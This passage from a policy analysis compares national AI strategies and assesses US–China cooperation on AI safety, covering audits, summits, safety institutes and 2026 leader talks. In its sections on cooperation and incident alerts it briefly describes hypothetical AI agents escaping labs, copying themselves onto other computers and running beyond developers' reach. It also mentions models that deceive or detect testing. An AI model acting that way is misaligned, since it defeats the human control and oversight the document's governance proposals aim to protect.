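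Eight in ten of the countries that answered said their plans referred to all five of the OECD's ethical principles for AI. Only 45 percent had a clearly defined AI budget. Every country that answered had a body responsible for overseeing AI rules, but only half had published guidelines for it to apply.

The auditors also found problems with the documents that text studies rely on. Lithuania drafted a strategy in 2019, but its government never approved it. Faveri and Bhasin still count Lithuania among the countries with a strategy, Antoine and Chalmers place it in China's cluster, and Papyshev and Yarime had classified it years earlier. All of them presumably used the draft, which was not binding. Faveri and Bhasin count ten of the 12 audited countries as having a national AI strategy, but the auditors found that only six had approved a dedicated one. The others covered AI in a broader digital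 plan, ran separate programmes, or had only a draft.

Wider surveys suggest a similar gap. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) found some commitment to responsible AI in 128 of 135 governments, but an average score of only about 35 out of 100. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) looked at 24 countries as of 31 August 2026 and rated whether each had reasonably stable arrangements for particular tasks:

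| Task | Share of the 24 countries with stable arrangements |
| --- | --- |
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Responding to incidents and learning from them | About 40% |
| Testing systems by trying to make them fail | Under 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
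| Limiting what AI systems may do in use | About a fifth |

Chinese institutions led this work, with contributors from several Chinese AI companies, though one of its three leaders was a Cambridge researcher. It relied on public information, so a country that tests models in secret would score badly. Even so, the order of the tasks is believable. Governments have converged most on tasks that a committee can do and least on tasks that need engineers or authority over companies.

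Budgets don't follow the text clusters either. According to Stanford HAI, Britain awarded about $1.6 billion in public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, Germany $505 million and France $320 million. France and Germany share a cluster, but Germany's total is more than 50% higher. Contracts are an imperfect measure because they leave out grants and the salaries of a government's own experts.

### One promise kept, one delayed and one overtaken

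Britain's testing institute is a good example of follow-through, because Labour ministers have kept it going since replacing the government that founded it. This fits Bareis and Katzenbach's account well. Once the institute had staff, and companies had got used to working with it, closing it would have been harder than keeping it. A study of the main British strategy alone would largely miss this.

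In the UK, Labour's promised binding rules for the most powerful models have been delayed. In January 2026, the law firm Lewis Silkin wrote that "a year of promises has yielded little by way of binding AI legislation", and its *AI report card update!* (2026) correctly predicted that this would continue. The firm also expected the EU's "implementation engine" to keep turning despite talk of pauses, but six months later EU lawmakers postponed the main duties for high-risk systems.

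Of these two British promises, Labour kept the one it inherited from another party but not its own, most likely because the inherited one was easier to keep. Ministers can hire testers with money they already control, while a law needs time in Parliament and has to pass despite lobbying by the companies it would bind.

The US AI Action Plan includes research on controlling AI and tests for dangerous abilities. In January 2026, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a congressional committee that the plan came down to three priorities, which Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* lists as removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. Neither the control research nor the testing was among them.

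American conduct matched those three priorities for about five months. The administration then set up a review of frontier models and briefly used export controls to restrict two of them, which was close to the opposite of removing barriers and exporting technology. No policy text had changed before officials saw what the new models could do.

The plan's promise of dominance depended partly on private investment. Stanford HAI puts American public spending on AI contracts and grants at $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. Private investors in the United States spent about fourteen times as much in 2025 alone. An American strategy can therefore succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with what officials wrote.

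### What a text can predict

A national AI strategy predicts routine spending better than it predicts legislation. Canada's AI bill lapsed while its research programme survived, which fits the pattern in Britain, as does Australia's decision to abandon its plan for mandatory guardrails. South Korea and the EU are exceptions because they did pass AI laws. These are too few cases to establish a rule, but it would be sensible to give less weight to any promise to regulate until a bill is before a legislature.

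Governments are more likely to act on detailed plans. An earlier study of 34 national plans by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, found that most were vague about how governments would carry them out, according to Global Government Forum's *National AI strategies more aspirational than practical, report finds*. EUROSAI's auditors found that plans led to action more often where one body was clearly in charge and ministries coordinated their work. They also recommend measurable goals and a traceable budget.

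Tone is a much worse guide, partly because it depends on the audience. Ethiopia's ministers, for example, hardly mention safety in their speeches, although it is fairly prominent in the national strategy.

The powers officials already hold are a better guide to how a government will behave in an emergency than any AI strategy is. The American government could restrict Anthropic's models within days because Congress had already created export controls for other purposes. British ministers who were just as alarmed could only have asked the company to restrict them.

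Canada's June 2026 strategy offers a chance to test this. It allocates a specific amount to the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so the institute will probably get most of that money. The promised certification scheme for trustworthy AI is less likely to be delivered, given complaints that nobody is clearly in charge of carrying out the strategy.

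## What the differences mean for international cooperation on safety

An AI agent that escapes from a laboratory in California could enter a hospital's network in Shanghai within minutes. American and Chinese officials would then have to deal with each other, although they disagree about what makes AI safe and who should oversee it. People hold at least three views on how much such disagreements matter.

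Governments need a shared idea of risk before they can cooperate on safety, because negotiators can't write a rule until they agree on what it covers. If China and the United States promised to report "serious AI safety incidents" to each other, a Chinese official might report a chatbot that spread banned political material, since *anquan* means both safety and security. An American official might not consider that an incident. Each government would soon suspect the other of abusing the promise.

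Another view is that a few narrow common interests are enough for countries to cooperate. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated during the Cold War to prevent unintended nuclear detonations. They didn't need to agree about anything else, because an accidental explosion would have been bad for both.

Pessimists think shared words give false comfort, because leaders sign a declaration on "safe" AI while each means something different by it, and the public assumes that somebody is dealing with the problem. In ChinaTalk in September 2026, Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, described a precedent. During Xi Jinping's 2015 visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed not to knowingly support hacking that steals trade secrets for commercial advantage. Neither trusted the other to judge "intent", and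 the agreement didn't last.

### Forty-four documents from two countries

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, technical standards and company papers. They collected the documents in April 2024, and most dated from 2023 or later. They read the documents line by line in the original languages and marked 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI.

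Two of the researchers then independently rated how much the countries overlapped on each subject and discussed any disagreements. "Strong" meant that most or all passages showed the same understanding, "moderate" meant some overlap but important differences, and "weak" meant that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
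| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, experts and others together |
| Moderate | Systems that fail in unusual conditions; bias; models nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; deliberate attempts to make systems fail |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

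The overlap was at least moderate on every major risk except privacy. There was less agreement about what to do, and the two responses with strong overlap require little of governments. For example, two governments can both consult experts and still reject each other's experts.

"Moderate" can also cover large differences. For example, American and Chinese documents both mention chemical weapons. Biden's officials wanted to know how much a model would add to what a weapon maker could already find online. CAICT, the Chinese state think tank, treated hazardous chemicals in its tests as forbidden content, grouped with gambling and pornography. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents could pass the Chinese test but fail the American one if a skilled user can get around the refusal.

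The study has several limits. Much of its American evidence came from Biden's executive order, which Trump cancelled after the researchers had finished their analysis. Companies wrote 48 percent of the Chinese passages, whereas 85 percent of the American ones came from the executive branch, so the study partly compares Chinese companies with the US government. Alibaba can't negotiate for China, although it may influence Chinese policy. Siddiqui and colleagues also didn't calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders, so another team might well move a subject up or down a row.

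*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), a longer version for policymakers, leaves out topics that were too sensitive for talks. That is sensible when recommending an agenda, but it means the recommendations make the relationship as a whole look better than it is.

Some of the positions have since changed. In 2024 the American documents discussed models that evade human control much more than the Chinese ones did, but China's safety framework now gives this danger more prominence than America's AI Action Plan does. The ratings are therefore more useful as a list of subjects to raise than as a description of either government's current position.

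Chinese concern about loss of control wasn't entirely new, though. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes a passage from China's February 2024 chatbot requirements that tells providers to be wary of models able to deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and it collects similar warnings from scientists in both countries. But Wasil and Durgin searched specifically for people who acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection can't show how common such worries are.

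### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international summits are a good test of whether shared wording leads to action. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU agreed that the most capable models posed risks from misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Several developers accepted government testing, and the summit led to the International AI Safety Report, which scientists continue to update.

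The consensus weakened quickly. Siddiqui and colleagues note that China didn't join the governments' statement at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, although the Chinese developer Zhipu signed the safety pledges for companies.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts widened the agenda to include jobs, the environment and access to AI. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the declaration. It still called for safe AI but omitted the Bletchley warnings about catastrophic harm and loss of control. France also used the summit to launch Current AI, a foundation that funds AI in the public interest.

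The United States and Britain both refused to sign the declaration, for different reasons. The United States objected to the safety agenda, with Vice President JD Vance saying the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". British officials complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Both governments did sign the declaration in New Delhi in February 2026, as did China. About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, roughly three times as many as at Bletchley. The Indian hosts mainly emphasised skills, access and economic growth. The signatories supported secure, trustworthy and robust AI but did not repeat the warning about control. Their main projects were voluntary, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a shared collection of tools for making it trustworthy.

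The pessimists seem to be right about these declarations. More governments signed as the text required less of them. The UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on AI, which the United States led and China co-sponsored, has a similar weakness. It describes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as reliable, ethical, inclusive and respectful of human rights, among other things. Governments with very different views of human rights could all support that description.

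The narrower New Delhi agenda is only partly a retreat. For a government whose main worry is exclusion, a summit focused on access addresses a real danger that Bletchley largely ignored. India's presence also gives governments without frontier developers more influence than they had in 2023.

### The institutes and the United Nations

The international network of AI safety institutes has done more practical work with less public attention. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member. The institutes have since run joint tests, including tests of AI agents and of models in several languages, partly to learn why two teams can get different results from the same model.

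In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name suits a group of testers, and the change doesn't seem to have stopped the members from working together. This is decent evidence that governments can compare tests without agreeing on what to call the problem. It is weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because most of the members already trusted each other.

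The UN offers much wider membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise research on AI without recommending policies, and a yearly dialogue for governments. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI, so whether a machine may choose a target is outside their remit.

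The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The United States objected mainly to the UN having this role at all, so a better definition of risk would not have changed its vote.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president in nine years, according to Fudan University (2026). He and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. According to Xiao, the two governments had held no such talks since May 2024.

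The US and China had different ideas of what their talks on AI guardrails were for. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he didn't think the talks would be happening if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He wanted to build in American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world", which Chinese officials presumably did not think they had agreed to.

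US and Chinese economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the wider consultations "candid, in-depth and constructive". Xi then visited Washington, and both governments confirmed that they would set up a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports plans to speed up work on military crisis communications, but no major breakthroughs.

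The US and Chinese governments used different names for their talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had chosen that term. China's foreign ministry called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They still agreed to talk, so governments evidently don't need a shared vocabulary to begin.

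The difference between the Chinese and US positions may matter more later. Xi asked both countries to keep AI under human control and to use their strengths "rather than guard against each other" (People's Daily, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties*, 2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, supported dialogue but said it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

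*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. Bessent wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, neither of which appeared in China's public summary. The governments had announced no date by 17 November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and it is unclear whether they count that meeting as the promised session.

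In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules for AI and Xi called for cooperation on its security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase that could cover many different commitments.

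Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This commitment is broader than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions about nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets chosen by software is "involved" in the decision but may not control it.

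*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes between the United States and China. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new American chip restrictions could strain the relationship further. China's standards committee counts such restrictions among the risks of AI, so China objects on safety grounds to a measure the United States takes for security.

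### What might survive the distrust

Before the September summit, Xiao and Kimmel both tried to identify subjects on which the two countries might still cooperate. Xiao recommends starting with misuse by terrorists, criminals and other groups outside government. The two countries could, for example, list kinds of infrastructure that should be off limits to AI-enabled attacks and make their systems for labelling AI-generated content compatible.

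Xiao's other proposals concern technical failures and social effects. A joint working group could compare methods for testing models and reporting incidents, and officials could discuss children's safety and jobs, which are less sensitive topics. Xiao also wants places where researchers can talk without risking their careers or future travel, and asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a meeting. The proposals are fairly practical. Xiao criticises both sides, and faults Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda.

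Kimmel asked thirteen experts to rate twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 on how feasible and how valuable progress would be. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and the other six worked on unofficial dialogues about AI safety.

Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable but disagreed about whether it was feasible. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent: nuclear risk, and using new models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The unofficial group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were chemical, biological and similar weapons, biosecurity controls on models, groups outside government, and nuclear risk.

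With so few people, the exact ranking means little. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel also found the experts through personal contacts and referrals, and the former officials included nobody who had negotiated for China. The gap between the groups is more informative. People who have taken part in failed talks expect less from new ones, and they have seen obstacles that no document on AI mentions, such as China's suspension of several dialogues after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022.

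### Rival organisations and a renewed partnership

Some of the competition is over who organises cooperation. The United States set up Pax Silica with partner countries in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other things AI depends on. China has launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xiao reports that some people in Washington see it as a response to Pax Silica.

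Neither organisation is mainly about preventing accidents or loss of control. Pax Silica fits the American worry about depending on a rival, while the Chinese organisation appeals to countries that fear exclusion. A country may want both. India, for example, joined Pax Silica in February 2026, but its government also wants cheaper access to computing and models. The danger for safety work is that governments come to treat a shared test or an incident database as a sign of loyalty, and refuse a useful tool because of which country offers it.

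Cooperation is much easier between Britain and Canada. On 13 October 2026 they renewed their May 2024 agreement, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The original agreement was about the "Science of AI Safety" and the new one is about "AI security", while the Canadian institute still has "Safety" in its name. These differences do not seem to have hindered cooperation.

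British and Canadian officials plan to exchange information about frontier models, develop compatible security standards and learn from each other's testing methods. The two governments are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. That channel depends on decades of trust, so it can't easily be copied for talks with China, or even Kenya.

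### Incident alerts

The American and Chinese governments both want to be warned if a dangerous AI system escapes human control, and neither has to change its domestic laws to warn the other. Their disagreements about political content and regulation therefore matter fairly little for this kind of cooperation, and the main obstacle is deciding what to report.

According to Stan, American officials proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats. An agent that quietly copied itself onto a university's computers might not qualify until it did serious damage. A Chinese definition based on *anquan* could instead include too much. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

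Officials could avoid much of this by agreeing on a list of events instead of a definition. The list could include an AI agent entering computers in the other country without permission, and a model running on servers its developer can't reach. Neither side would have to say whether these were failures of safety or security.

However, governments can only share what they know, and Washington and Beijing rely largely on developers to report AI incidents voluntarily. The other side also has to answer, which an agreed definition cannot ensure. During the 2023 spy balloon crisis, the Chinese military didn't connect a call from the US defence secretary on a line meant for such emergencies.

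### Shared tests

Governments can share tests of reliability without agreeing on politics. If a medical model gives a patient the wrong dose, American and Chinese testers can both recognise the error. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend technical discussions, separate from those on national security, about reliability, robustness and deliberate attempts to make systems fail. This would also help India and African countries, whose officials want tests in local languages and conditions.

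Political content is different, because the Chinese and American standards conflict directly. The sensible course is to leave those questions out.

Dangerous capabilities are harder to leave out of cooperation, but secrecy limits what countries can share. A detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen may itself help someone make one. A hacking test can also reveal which weaknesses a government knows about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested, according to EconoTimes, that the two countries begin by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information. They might compare, for instance, how long a test should last or how testers can tell whether a model has detected that it is being tested.

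### Limits on misuse

The narrow-interest view is most convincing on terrorism. American, Chinese, European and Indian officials all have reason to stop a small group from making a biological weapon, even if they disagree about free speech, markets and human rights. They could all require suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers, for example, without slowing anyone's AI research much.

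Governments agree less about restricting an ability they want for themselves. A ban on AI-assisted hacking by criminals is easy to support, but a ban on hacking by states would cover governments' own intelligence agencies. Xiao suggests voluntary lists of unacceptable attacks, but the 2015 agreement on trade secrets shows how easily a government can deny breaking such a promise.

Differences in framing matter more for disinformation. A Chinese regulator may treat a video calling for political reform as harmful misuse, while an American court would protect it as speech. The two governments could still cooperate against scams that use cloned voices to trick pensioners into sending money. For "misuse" to be a workable category, negotiators therefore have to specify which crime they mean.

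Open models are another source of conflict. China promotes them, and many poorer countries want them as an alternative to expensive foreign services. A government most concerned about misuse may want to restrict the same models, because nobody can recall the copies once a model is released. Better translation won't resolve this conflict, because the benefits and dangers are both real.

### Limits on dangerous systems

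Limiting the building or release of the most dangerous systems would require the most from governments. Wasil and Durgin report that scientists from China and Western countries, meeting at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, have proposed "red lines" that would require a developer to shut down a system and every copy of it. Governments have begun to discuss similar ideas. The Cabinet Office says Canada's prime minister signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the UN in September 2026, and Britain wants to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to promote international guardrails.

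Xi and Trump have both asked for AI that people can control, so the main obstacle isn't a failure to notice the danger. But the Trump administration is more afraid of falling behind China than of this danger. Kimmel warns that Chinese officials may see a proposed limit as a covert way to contain their country's rise. Governments without frontier developers could also see a limit as a way to preserve the lead of those who already have powerful models.

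A shared idea of risk would help, but governments would also need a way to check on each other. Two governments could agree completely about how an AI system might escape control and still both keep building one, because each feared that the other would cheat. British officials are exploring how hardware could help verify what developers do, but inspectors would still need access to data centres that companies and armies want to keep secret.

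Limits on particular uses of AI are more realistic for now. In 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. They could agree because neither had to give up a model, a chip or a lead in research.
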